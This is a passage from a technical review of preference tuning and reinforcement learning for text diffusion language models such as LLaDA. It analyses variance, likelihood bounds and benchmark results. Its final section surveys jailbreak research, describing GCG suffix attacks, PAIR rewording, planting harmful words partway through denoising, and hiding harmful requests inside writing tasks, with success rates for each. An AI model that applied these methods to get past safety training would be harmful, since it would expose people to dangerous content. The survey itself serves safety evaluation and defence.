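Here $V_t$ is the variance from the choice of timestep and $V_m$ is the variance from the choice of mask. Suppose they are 8 and 4. Eight timesteps with one mask each give a variance of 1.5, while one timestep with eight masks gives 8.5. Both use eight samples, and for any fixed number of samples, one mask per timestep is always the best allocation. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that most of the variance in estimates of the bound comes from the timestep. It recommends choosing the timesteps by a fixed rule, as in ordinary numerical integration, instead of at random.

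Finally, VRPO uses the same timesteps and masks for the tuned model and the reference model. The score depends on the difference between their bounds, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{B}_\theta-\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat{B}_\theta)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}})-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{B}_\theta,\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A mask that hides difficult words lowers both models' estimates, so most of its effect cancels in the difference between them. If each estimate has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.99, sharing the draws reduces the variance of the difference from 200 to 2. At the start of tuning the two models are identical, so shared draws remove the noise completely, but it returns as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues call sharing draws antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

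### Training and results

The researchers trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, with eight samples per bound and $\beta=0.2$. This took about 405 H100 GPU-hours, which they estimate is less than 0.5% of the compute used for the model's original training. About 35% of the pairs concerned creative writing, 18% factual questions, 16% language-processing tasks and 14% mathematics. Another 15% covered recommendation tasks, code and reasoning, and only about 2% covered safety and everything else.

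LLaDA 1.5 scored higher than LLaDA on all nine main benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, the score rose from 62.2 to 66.2. Other gains were small, such as a rise from 42.2 to 42.6 on harder mathematics problems. In a separate check of general abilities, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 37.0 to 35.7.

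The researchers replaced some of the preferred answers with answers from stronger language models, so some of LLaDA 1.5's improvement may come from imitating those models rather than from comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. They did not separate the two effects by training a version on the preferred answers alone.

Decoding also differed between the models because the researchers used the best settings they found for each model on each benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, LLaDA did best when it filled all 512 positions as one block, while LLaDA 1.5 did best with blocks of 32. A decoding adjustment that stopped the sampler from ending answers too early raised LLaDA's HumanEval score from 47.6 to 49.4, compared with 52.4 after preference tuning.

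### The ablation

To test the remedies separately, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of timesteps, the number of masks at each timestep and whether the two models shared their draws. They measured the variances on 128 preference pairs, repeating the random draws eight times. Storing the full gradient took too much memory, so they measured its variance in just one layer. Arena-Hard, in the last column, uses another language model to judge answers to difficult user requests.

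| Timesteps × masks | Shared draws | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before tuning | none | none | none | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
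| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Going from one sample to eight cut the score variance from 44.0 to 1.0 and raised GSM8K from 80.1 to 83.3. The other eight main benchmarks also rose. This is good evidence that more samples help, but it does not prove that lower variance is the whole reason, because with eight samples the tuned model also trains on eight partly masked versions of each answer instead of one.

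The variances are rough measurements. Eight times as many samples should reduce the variance to about 5.5, but the measured value was 1.0. A few extreme draws, such as those that mask a single difficult token, may have inflated the single-draw variance. In theory, four masks at one timestep also cannot reduce the variance below a quarter of the single-draw value, or 11.0, but the measured value was 7.3.

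Spreading four samples over four timesteps worked better on all three benchmarks in the table than drawing four masks at one timestep. The differences were modest, at 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on Arena-Hard.

### Why a thousandfold rise in variance did little damage

Without shared draws, the score variance rose from 2.2 to 2183.7. Yet GSM8K fell only from 82.8 to 82.0, and Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6, the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. HumanEval fell more, from 51.2 to 47.0, which is below its score before tuning.

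Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws may help the model generalise by exposing it to more varied data. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the tuned model trains on four partly masked versions of each answer in both settings. Separate draws add versions only for the reference model, which isn't trained.

The DPO gradient offers a better explanation. The score's value affects an update only through the weight $\sigma(-\hat{s}_\theta)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so even an extremely noisy score can push the weight only to either end of that range. The other factor, the gradient of the score, depends only on the tuned model's bounds because the reference model is frozen, so sharing draws with the reference model doesn't change it.

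The measurements fit this account. Separate draws multiplied the score variance by about 1,000 but the gradient variance by only about 4. The resulting gradient variance of 10.6 is lower than the 13.0 for a single shared sample, the setting with the worst GSM8K score. Gradient variance does not fully predict GSM8K scores, however, since the model with four masks at one timestep had a gradient variance of only 4.7 but scored lower than the model without shared draws.

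A variance of 2183.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 47. If the noise affects all pairs to a similar extent, each pair's weight is close to 0 or 1 almost at random, and the weights average about one half whether or not the model orders the pairs correctly. Training then still makes winners more probable and losers less probable, but it no longer concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. This may matter little when the model sees each pair only once, but it could matter more with repeated passes, because the weight also shrinks DPO's updates on pairs the model has already learnt.

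Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 0.8-point drop is about 11 problems. HumanEval has only 164, so its 4.2-point drop is about 7. The researchers report one score per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

### A single sample at larger scale

*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a later and larger family of text diffusion models, tuned with DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs using one sample per bound instead of eight. The developers also set $\beta$ to 0.1, half the value used for LLaDA 1.5. If the bounds are equally noisy, halving $\beta$ alone reduces the variance of the score to a quarter.

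More pairs can partly substitute for more samples, since random errors in the updates also average out over the pairs. LLaDA 1.5 used 2.8 million samples for its preferred answers (eight for each of 350,000 pairs), and LLaDA2.0 used 1.5 million if its developers also went through the data once. But more pairs do not remove the bias from the curved loss function, because that bias depends on the noise in each score.

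The models also differ in architecture. LLaDA2.0 started from autoregressive models, and its bound treats an answer as a series of blocks, each predicted with all the earlier blocks visible. This may make the estimates less noisy. The developers do not report comparing one sample with several, so their choice shows that DPO with a single sample is practical at this scale but doesn't show that the noise is harmless.

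### Learning from single ratings

User feedback often consists of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer instead of a preference pair. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) adapts LLaDA's preference tuning to such ratings. Its method, ELBO-KTO, builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which was designed for autoregressive models and has a training objective that draws on the psychology of gains and losses.

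For each answer, ELBO-KTO estimates how far its bound has risen relative to the reference model, $\hat{r}=\hat{B}_\theta(y\mid x)-\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It then compares this with the average rise $\hat{b}$ over all the answers in the training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{good}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\hat{r}-\hat{b}))\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bad}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{bad}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\hat{b}-\hat{r}))\big].$$

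The factors $\lambda$ set the relative importance of good and bad answers. Suppose the bounds of four answers have risen by 12, 8, 6 and 2, for an average of 7. With $\beta=0.1$ and both factors set to 1, a good answer whose bound has risen by 12 has a loss of 0.378, and a bad answer whose bound has risen by 8 has a loss of 0.525. The original KTO uses the KL divergence from the reference model instead of this average, but estimating that divergence would take a lot of compute for a text diffusion model.

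The average also limits the error from the bound gap. A change in the gap cancels in DPO if it is the same for the winner and the loser, but in ELBO-KTO it cancels only if it is the same for every answer in the batch. This is a stricter condition because those answers belong to different prompts.

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct separately on two public datasets. GPT-4o-mini then compared the tuned model's answers to held-out prompts with those of the original model, in both orders. The researchers also had it judge LLaDA 1.5 and the answers that came with the datasets:

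| Answers compared with those of LLaDA 8B Instruct | Win rate, kto-mix-14k | Win rate, UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Good answers in the dataset | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Bad answers in the dataset | 47.3% | 40.0% |

With GPT-4.1-mini as a second judge, ELBO-KTO had similar win rates of 63.8% and 62.2%. Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LLaDA 1.5 gives ELBO-KTO an advantage, because only ELBO-KTO was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. The comparison therefore does not show that single ratings are better than pairs. For UltraFeedback-Binary, the researchers obtained the single ratings by splitting existing pairs.

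Removing good answers from the training data reduced the win rate much more than removing bad ones. This is convenient for general quality, but safety training relies partly on examples of what a model should not write.

In a workshop presentation of the same work, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026) added an ablation on kto-mix-14k. Two, four and eight samples gave win rates of 57.0%, 62.5% and 65.9%, which agrees with the results for LLaDA 1.5. How the samples were allocated made no clear difference. Eight masks at one timestep gave 66.0%, practically the same as one mask at each of eight timesteps. Shared draws may explain this, because much of the timestep noise cancels when both models use the same timestep.

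Separate draws for the two models lowered the win rate from 65.9% to 61.1%, a clearer drop than LLaDA 1.5 showed on most benchmarks. The shape of the loss function may be responsible. KTO weights each example in proportion to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the scaled difference from the batch average. This weight peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and falls towards zero on both sides. If noise shifts $u$ from 0 to 5 or −5, the weight drops to about 0.007 and the model learns almost nothing from the example. In DPO, the same noise leaves the average weight at 0.5. The harm from a noisy likelihood estimate therefore depends on the loss function as well as the amount of noise.

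### Noise across pairs, not across positions

None of these benchmarks measures safety or alignment depth, and neither group compared the tuned and untuned models position by position. Other researchers tested LLaDA 1.5's safety.

The form of the estimate gives no reason to think noise would confine alignment to the first words of an answer. A draw that masks $l$ of $L$ tokens includes any given token with probability $l/L$ and multiplies its log-probability by $L/l$. These factors cancel, so every position counts equally on average. More noise makes each update less reliable at all positions, but it does not shift weight toward the early ones.

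A more plausible danger is that a model tuned on noisy estimates might refuse ordinary harmful requests reliably but miss unusual ones, even if its refusals do not depend on their opening words. Once a model refuses most harmful requests, the safety pairs it still orders wrongly are likely to involve unusual or disguised requests. DPO normally gives these pairs the most weight, and noise reduces that weight. However, LLaDA 1.5's training data contains so few safety pairs that the choice of data could easily have a larger effect than the noise.

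## Lowering a bound versus lowering a probability: reinforcement learning for text diffusion models

Drawing more samples reduces the noise in LLaDA 1.5's likelihood estimates but doesn't change the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood. This gap matters most when training aims to make an output less likely. The log-likelihood is never below the bound, so raising the bound on a good output raises the minimum its log-likelihood can take, but lowering the bound on a bad output doesn't limit how likely that output can be. Suppose a harmful answer has a log-likelihood of −40 and a bound of −43, and training moves the bound to −60. The log-likelihood may have fallen to −57, which would make the answer about 24 million times less likely. Or it may still be near −40, with the gap up from 3 to 20, which would leave the answer about as likely as before.

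*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which trains robot controllers and similar models on bounds, notes that raising the bound can both increase the likelihood and shrink the gap. *DiPOD* describes the unfavourable case, in which training lowers the bound on a penalised output by widening the gap. Safety training consists largely of penalising outputs, so this problem is the strongest theoretical reason to expect shallower alignment from training on a bound than on an exact likelihood.

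### How a bound can fall while the probability stays high

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, use a two-token text to show that training can lower the bound on a text's likelihood much more than the likelihood itself. Suppose a model fills two positions one at a time in random order, and gives each token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.8, whether or not the other token is already visible. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the bound equals its logarithm, −0.45. Training then cuts the probability of the first token when the second is already visible to 0.0001, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The bound falls to −4.94, which would correspond to a likelihood of 0.007. But the true likelihood is 0.32, because the model still fills the first position first half the time.

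Lowering the bound also pushes hardest in the wrong place, on probabilities that are already low. Let $a$ be the probability of the first word when the second is visible, and $b$ its probability when both are hidden. The first word contributes $\tfrac12(\log a+\log b)$ to the bound, with slope $1/(2a)$ in $a$ and $1/(2b)$ in $b$. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.8, the slope is eight times as steep for $a$.

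An autoregressive model has only one route through a text, so making a single token improbable really does make the recorded answer less likely.

The same problem can affect the loser in DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, lowering the loser's bound by 17 adds 1.7 to the preference score. For a new pair, this cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.17 and the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.15, even if the loser's probability hasn't changed. Later updates then depend more on other pairs.

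Two things limit the damage. First, probabilities add up to one, so if the bounds guarantee that refusals have a total probability of at least 0.99, all other answers together have at most 0.01. But this guarantee requires summing over the many possible wordings of a refusal, and it no longer holds once an attacker fixes some of the words. Second, reinforcement learning partly corrects itself, because a harmful answer that is still likely will appear in the model's samples again and be penalized again. DPO on a fixed set of pairs lacks this correction because it doesn't train on new samples from the model.

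### An upper bound for penalised outputs

Wang and colleagues keep the lower bound for outputs that score above the average for their prompt and use an upper bound for those that score below it. The derivation starts from the ratio $r(z)=\pi_\theta(y,z\mid x)/q(z\mid y)$, whose average over paths $z$ is the exact likelihood. Raising the ratios to a power $\beta\ge1$ before averaging, and undoing the power afterwards, gives more influence to the largest ones. The result can therefore only be higher than the plain average:

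$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log r(z)]\;\le\;\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[r(z)^\beta\big].$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. For the answer "I cannot help", which has a probability of 0.08 under three orders and 0.02 under the other three, the lower bound was −3.22 and the log-likelihood was −3.00. The upper bound is −2.84 with $\beta=2$ and equals the log-likelihood with $\beta=1$.

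The right-hand side still averages over whole paths, which takes too much computation. For a text of one token it simplifies, because the model reveals that token only once and the ratio for every other step is 1. For $n$ tokens, the ratios multiply. Wang and colleagues replace the average of this product with a product of separate averages, and add a constant $C$ to keep the inequality valid:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\le\frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde y}\left[\frac{m_i}{t}\,p_\theta(y_i\mid\tilde y,x)^\beta\right]+C.$$

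Here $t$ is the masking rate, $\tilde y$ is the partly masked answer, and $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is masked and 0 otherwise. The lower bound uses the same quantities but takes the logarithm before averaging.

The constant does not depend on the model, so it does not affect the gradient, and the researchers leave it out. If masking takes place over $T$ equally likely steps, every path has probability $T^{-n}$ and $C=(n^2/\beta)\log T$. With 128 steps and $\beta=1$, $C$ is 19.4 for two tokens and about 318,000 for 256 tokens. A log-likelihood is never above zero, so an upper bound this loose guarantees nothing in practice. The constant disappears when $\beta$ is at least $n$, but the researchers used $\beta$ between 1 and 2 for answers of up to 256 tokens.

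The formula does change where training pushes. In the two-token example with $\beta=2$, the slope is eight times as steep for $b$ as for $a$, so training first closes the most open route. With $\beta=1$, the two slopes are equal. Estimates of the upper bound are biased when they use few samples, and the researchers drew only two per answer. Their preferred version therefore averages the upper and lower bounds for penalised outputs.

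### What the ablation isolates

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct separately on four tasks. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, and two kinds of puzzle. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the Sudoku puzzles have a 4 × 4 grid. The tuned versions below differ in how they treat answers that score below average:

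| Treatment of below-average answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Average of both bounds | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the lower bound on bad answers was much better than ignoring them, adding 21.6 points on Countdown and 13.6 on Sudoku. Such large gains would be surprising if it had mostly widened the gap. Switching to the upper bound changed the scores by between −0.7 and 3.7 points, and averaging the two bounds added 1.0 to 7.6 points over the lower bound alone. On Sudoku, the model trained with the lower bound learnt quickly but levelled off early, as expected from the one-sided argument.

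The comparison somewhat favours the upper bound, because the researchers chose $\beta$ by test accuracy and the lower bound has no such setting. On Countdown, the upper bound beat the lower one only with $\beta=2$. On Sudoku, the upper bound's score fell from 86.1 with $\beta=1$ to 37.7 with $\beta=1.5$. The best Countdown score, 71.5, came from $\beta=0.5$, where the formula is not an upper bound. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing what the gradient emphasises rather than from a guaranteed bound.

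Developers could also avoid lowering any bound or probability by adding a constant to all rewards so that none is negative. Wang and colleagues tried this with two training objectives, and Countdown accuracy reached only 25.4% and 31.6%. The model evidently learns something from penalties that it does not learn from rewards alone.

### The dispute over the gap

Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible for a well-trained model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) also calls the bound tight, citing its success in evaluation and in DPO. Wang and colleagues hold that the bound can bias training significantly. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap non-negligible, citing an earlier version of *DiPOD*.

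*DiPOD* offers a way to reconcile them. The gradient of the bound is the gradient of the log-likelihood minus that of the gap. When the gap is zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the first update follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. Later updates can open the gap, and part of each update then changes the gap instead of the likelihood. In a GSM8K run using the method from *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), reward first rose and then became unstable. Zhu and colleagues may therefore be right about the model only at the start of tuning.

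*DiPOD* addresses this by slightly raising the bound on every answer the model has just sampled, including bad ones. This shrinks the gap between the bound and the true likelihood. The same step would have no effect on average if training used exact likelihoods, since a model cannot make all its outputs more likely at once. Training still pushes against bad answers, because an answer with a penalty of −1 might have a net weight of −0.8 after this change.

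Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues measure the gap in their main experiments. They infer its effects from rewards and test scores, which also depend on other differences between the methods. *DUEL* (2026) may allow a more direct check. It derives an exact likelihood for models that choose the next positions by a deterministic rule, such as taking the most confident ones first. Under such a rule only one path leads to each text, so the text's likelihood is again a simple product. The usual bound applies to a different quantity, the likelihood under random order, so subtracting the bound from *DUEL*'s likelihood would not give the gap. *DUEL*'s likelihood would still show whether a penalised answer had become less likely under the decoder people use.

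### Training on one process, sampling from another

This difference between random order and the actual decoder is part of what Tang and colleagues call training-inference mismatch. Even a perfectly tight bound describes a model that fills positions in random order, while LLaDA usually works through blocks from left to right and first fills the positions where it is most confident. The likelihood ratios that correct the updates are therefore based on a different process from the one that generated the samples.

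Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatch by imitating the decoder in training. They picked one block, left earlier blocks visible, hid later ones and masked tokens at random only within the chosen block. Switching to this method from random masks over the whole answer raised Countdown accuracy from 45.4% to 69.3% with the upper bound and from 62.8% to 69.9% with the average of both bounds. On this task, the choice of masks mattered more than the choice between lower and upper bound.

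Matching training to the usual decoder carries a safety risk because it concentrates penalties on the partly filled answers that arise in ordinary use, and an attacker can create others by fixing words in unusual places. The tuned models still outperformed other methods when the researchers changed the block size or filled positions at random, which suggests that the training was not tied to one decoder. However, the tests did not include hostile input.

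### Keeping the bound but changing how training uses it

Ou and colleagues object to a different practice, splitting the bound into one term per token and treating each as that token's log-likelihood. Only the sum is a valid bound. Their method, ESPO, therefore treats the whole answer as a single action and compares its bound under the new model with its bound under the model that generated it:

$$\rho=\exp\left(\frac{B_\theta(y\mid x)-B_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}{L}\right).$$

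Dividing by the answer's length $L$ keeps the ratio manageable. If the bound of a 256-token answer rises by 0.1 per token, the ratio is over 100 billion without the division and 1.11 with it.

ESPO raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown and from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku, but only from 37.0% to 39.5% on mathematics problems from MATH. It uses the lower bound even for penalised answers, yet its Countdown score is well above SPG's 69.9%. This may be partly because ESPO stops lowering an answer's bound once the ratio falls below a set limit, so the gap can grow less in each round. Choi and colleagues also trained image models successfully with reinforcement learning while lowering the bounds of low-scoring pictures.

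*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds to models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. As in LLaDA2.0, the bound is a sum over blocks. The network receives a noisy and a clean copy of the answer together, with attention restricted so that no noisy block can attend to its own clean copy. One pass per noise level then covers every block.

The chain rule links the blocks exactly, as in an autoregressive model, so a gap between the bound and the true likelihood can arise only within a block, where the generation order is uncertain. With blocks of one token, the bound would be exact. In its slower, higher-quality mode, the larger model averaged 73.5 over 33 benchmarks, compared with 72.4 for LLaDA2.0. The new version can also revise tokens it has already written, so the gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

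### Doing without the likelihood of the whole answer

Tang and colleagues' method, GDSD, gives the model a target for its predictions on partly masked answers. If $A$ is an answer's reward relative to the average for its prompt, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde y}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid\tilde y,x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid\tilde y,x)}-\psi A\right)^2\right],$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the update. With $A=-1$ and $\psi=2$, the target is to cut the predicted probability of the hidden tokens to 14% of its old value, whichever tokens are hidden. Cutting it much further under one mask raises the loss, so the model gains nothing by closing one route completely and leaving others open. This addresses the one-sided problem more directly than a loose upper bound does. The formula omits a normalising constant, however, so the true likelihood need not fall by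 the same factor.

On Dream, a version that also adjusts the predictions averaged 91.4% on Sudoku, compared with 71.8% for ESPO. The advantage was smaller on LLaDA, and on Countdown this version scored 80.4%, slightly below ESPO's 81.0%.

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, treat each denoising step as an action. If $y_t$ is the partly filled answer with $t$ steps to go, $R$ the final reward and $V$ the reward expected from a given state, the gradient of the expected reward is

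$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R-V(y_{t+1})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{t+1},x)\Big].$$

This is exact and requires no likelihood for the finished text. It penalises the route the model took to a bad answer, and if the model later reaches the same answer by another route, training penalises that route too.

The practical version makes several approximations. It trains only on the steps where the model is most uncertain, typically eight, and ignores how the update affects the choice of positions. It estimates $V$ by letting the model fill all remaining positions at once and scoring the result. The selected steps were spread across the whole process, with somewhat more in the middle. In safety training, however, choosing uncertain steps could itself produce shallow alignment, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the method would mostly skip it.

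The following averages cover three answer lengths for LLaDA 8B Instruct:

| Method | Treatment of penalised answers | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step training, as run by Wang and colleagues | Probabilities of the steps taken | 46.1 | not reported |
| SPG | Average of upper and lower bound | 69.9 | 83.1 |
| ESPO | Lower bound of the whole answer | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| GDSD, basic version | Target for each masked answer | 83.1 | 85.4 |
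| Entropy-guided method with stepwise rewards | Probabilities of selected steps | 84.1 | 82.2 |

The two methods based on actual steps have the lowest and highest Countdown scores, so avoiding the bound does not by itself determine the result. Evaluation protocols also differ. Kunde and colleagues re-tested ESPO's published Sudoku model under their own protocol and got a best score of 72.9%, while Ou and colleagues report 92.7%.

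### Training collapse

Ou and colleagues report that reward collapsed in two Sudoku experiments. When they split the bound into token-level terms, reward rose at first but later collapsed. When they kept the bound whole but changed the estimate of the KL penalty, reward fluctuated violently and fell to zero midway through training. Replacing that estimate with half the squared difference between the two models' bounds made training stable.

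The bound gap may have contributed to the second collapse. The standard form of the unstable estimate is the plain difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the likelihoods are exact, minimising this difference on a model's own outputs has no effect on average, because the likelihoods cannot all fall together. When bounds are used instead, they can all fall if the gaps widen.

Collapse alone is poor evidence against bounds, though. *CPGD* (2025) reports that almost all the standard methods it tested collapsed on QwenVL2.5-7B, an autoregressive model with exact likelihoods. One cause was unstable ratios between the new and old models' probabilities, which can affect diffusion models too.

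### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Gains in reasoning show that penalties computed from bounds can change behaviour usefully, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular harmful answer has become improbable. Wang and colleagues test their models at a temperature of zero, so the decoder always takes the most probable word. A wrong answer whose probability drops from 60% to 40% can disappear from such a test, just like one that drops to nearly zero. But an attacker can sample repeatedly, and an answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

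Learning these tasks also leads the model to stop giving wrong answers in a way that has no close parallel in safety training. A Sudoku solution must satisfy fixed rules, so a model that learns the rules excludes many wrong grids at once. In safety training, a model can learn to refuse a request while keeping all the knowledge needed to answer it.

The experiments with SPG, ESPO, GDSD and the entropy-guided method cover mathematics, puzzles and code, and do not measure the suppression of harmful outputs. The "Agent & Alignment" category in Bie and colleagues' benchmarks tests instruction following and the use of software functions, not refusals. The one-sided argument therefore remains plausible but has not been tested directly. If it is correct and training on bounds closes only some routes to a harmful answer, changing the order in which the model fills its positions should bring that answer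 back.

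## How easily the safety training of text diffusion models is bypassed

Most safety tests of text diffusion models have used three open models: LLaDA 8B Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. These models resist some attacks designed for autoregressive models. But they often fail to refuse once part of a harmful answer is in place, even though they learned to fill in randomly hidden words instead of always working from left to right.

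### A suffix attack and two estimates of likelihood

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, ran the optimised-suffix attack GCG against LLaDA 1.5 on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% that other researchers had reported for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fairer, they forced LLaDA 1.5 to fill its positions strictly from left to right, but this removes only one of the differences between the two models.

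A low success rate can also mean that the attack itself worked badly. GCG tries to raise the likelihood of a harmful answer, so here the attacker has to rely on an estimate too. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, ran GCG on the same benchmark with two different substitutes for the likelihood, one that relies on random sampling and one that does not:

| Attacker's likelihood estimate | LLaDA 8B Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 | Hours per request |
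|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0% | 1.0% | none |
| Likelihood bound, estimated by random sampling | 20.0% | 12.5% | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Simpler estimate without sampling | 58.0% | 49.5% | 0.2 |

The result for LLaDA 1.5 is close to He and colleagues' 16% with the sampled bound, and close to the figure for Llama-3-8B with the simpler estimate. Much of the model's apparent resistance may therefore come from the attacker's difficulty estimating likelihoods rather than from safety training. The comparison is inexact because the two groups used different decoding orders and judges.

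Rates from separate studies are hard to compare. LLaDA 8B Instruct answered 15% of JailbreakBench's plain requests harmfully in He and colleagues' tests and 2.0% in Yamabe and Sakuma's. For PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, the rates were 18% and 44.3%. Harmful answers also became more common, even without an attack, when Yamabe and Sakuma gave the model 512 positions for its answer instead of 128. They suggest that a long row of masks leads to a long answer, and refusals are usually short.

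### Measuring safety while the text takes shape

He and colleagues credit the denoising process itself with making LLaDA 1.5 safer. In the early steps they saw fragments of consent, such as "Sure", which later steps often replaced with a refusal. To track this, they define a safety distance. If $x_t$ is the text with $t$ denoising steps to go and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe texts, the distance is

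$$D_t=1-P(x_t\in\mathcal{S}).$$

The distance has to be estimated by sampling because nobody can list every safe text. At each step, several texts are drawn from the model, and the estimate is the fraction that contain no phrase from a list of typical safety phrases. If 3 of 10 texts contain one, the estimated distance is 0.7. Averaged over 100 GCG prompts, the estimated distance fell as LLaDA 1.5 approached its final answer.

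They then assume that every step multiplies the distance by at most $\alpha_t$, a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, for example, 20 steps would reduce a distance of 0.8 to about 0.1. The effect of an attack that disturbs the text early would then fade before the end. Their formal guarantee comes from multiplying these factors together, so it depends on this assumption about the model.

The keyword check makes these measurements unreliable. In He and colleagues' results for LLaDA 1.5, PAIR succeeded 63% of the time according to keywords but only 16% according to an evaluator that judged the content, so many answers without a refusal phrase were harmless. Keyword checks can also miss harmful answers. In one of Yamabe and Sakuma's tests on LLaDA, keywords flagged 62.0% of the answers as harmful, while GPT-4o flagged 88.7%. Their list of refusal phrases includes "However" and "illegal", which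 can easily occur in a harmful answer. An early text may also lack a refusal phrase because it is not yet coherent. The distance would then fall as the wording improved, even if the model had not become safer.

In the usual LLaDA sampler, later steps can change the model's provisional guesses for masked positions but not words it has already fixed in place. The corrections that He and colleagues saw were presumably changes to these guesses.

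### When harmful words are already fixed

Yamabe and Sakuma tested what happens when harmful words become fixed. They assumed an attacker who can plant words from a harmful answer partway through denoising. LLaDA filled 128 positions in 128 steps, so an attack at step 16 planted about 16 words. One planted word raised the share of harmful answers from 2.0% to 17.3%, four raised it to 44.0%, and about 16 raised it to 88.7%.

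Keyword matching classed 62.0% of the final answers as harmful, even though the model still had 112 steps in which to recover after 16 words. That should have been plenty if denoising steadily moved texts towards safety. Even if every text had been unsafe at step 16, the share of unsafe texts fell by an average of at most about 0.4% per step over the remaining steps.

The planted words worked by making refusals unlikely. With four in place, the probability of any common refusal phrase was close to zero. In a test on a single request, some words unrelated to the request also lowered this probability, while words about the harmful subject did not do so consistently. Yamabe and Sakuma's explanation is that refusals often mention the harmful subject. The model seems to refuse when the text so far could belong to a familiar refusal, similar to how autoregressive models rely on a response's opening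 words.

An attacker can get past the refusals without controlling denoising. He et al. hid harmful requests inside ordinary-looking writing tasks, which worked 87% of the time on LLaDA 1.5 and 33% on Dream. In a small manual test, it also worked for 5 of 10 requests on Gemini Diffusion, Google's closed text diffusion model. The safety distance stayed high throughout denoising for disguised requests, so the process that supposedly corrects unsafe text did not start.

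In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured alignment depth more directly by adapting Qi and colleagues' per-token KL divergence to denoising steps. They took 150 harmful requests with harmful answers, revealed each answer one position at a time, and compared the aligned model's prediction for the next position with the base model's. For both LLaDA 8B Instruct and LLaDA 1.5, the divergence was high in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether they revealed the answer from left to right, in order of the model's confidence, or at random.

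Some of this decline would occur even without shallow alignment. As more of the answer becomes visible, the missing words become easier to guess, so any two competent models will agree more often. But the decline fits the planted-word results, where the models stopped refusing.

### Does random masking spread the safety signal?
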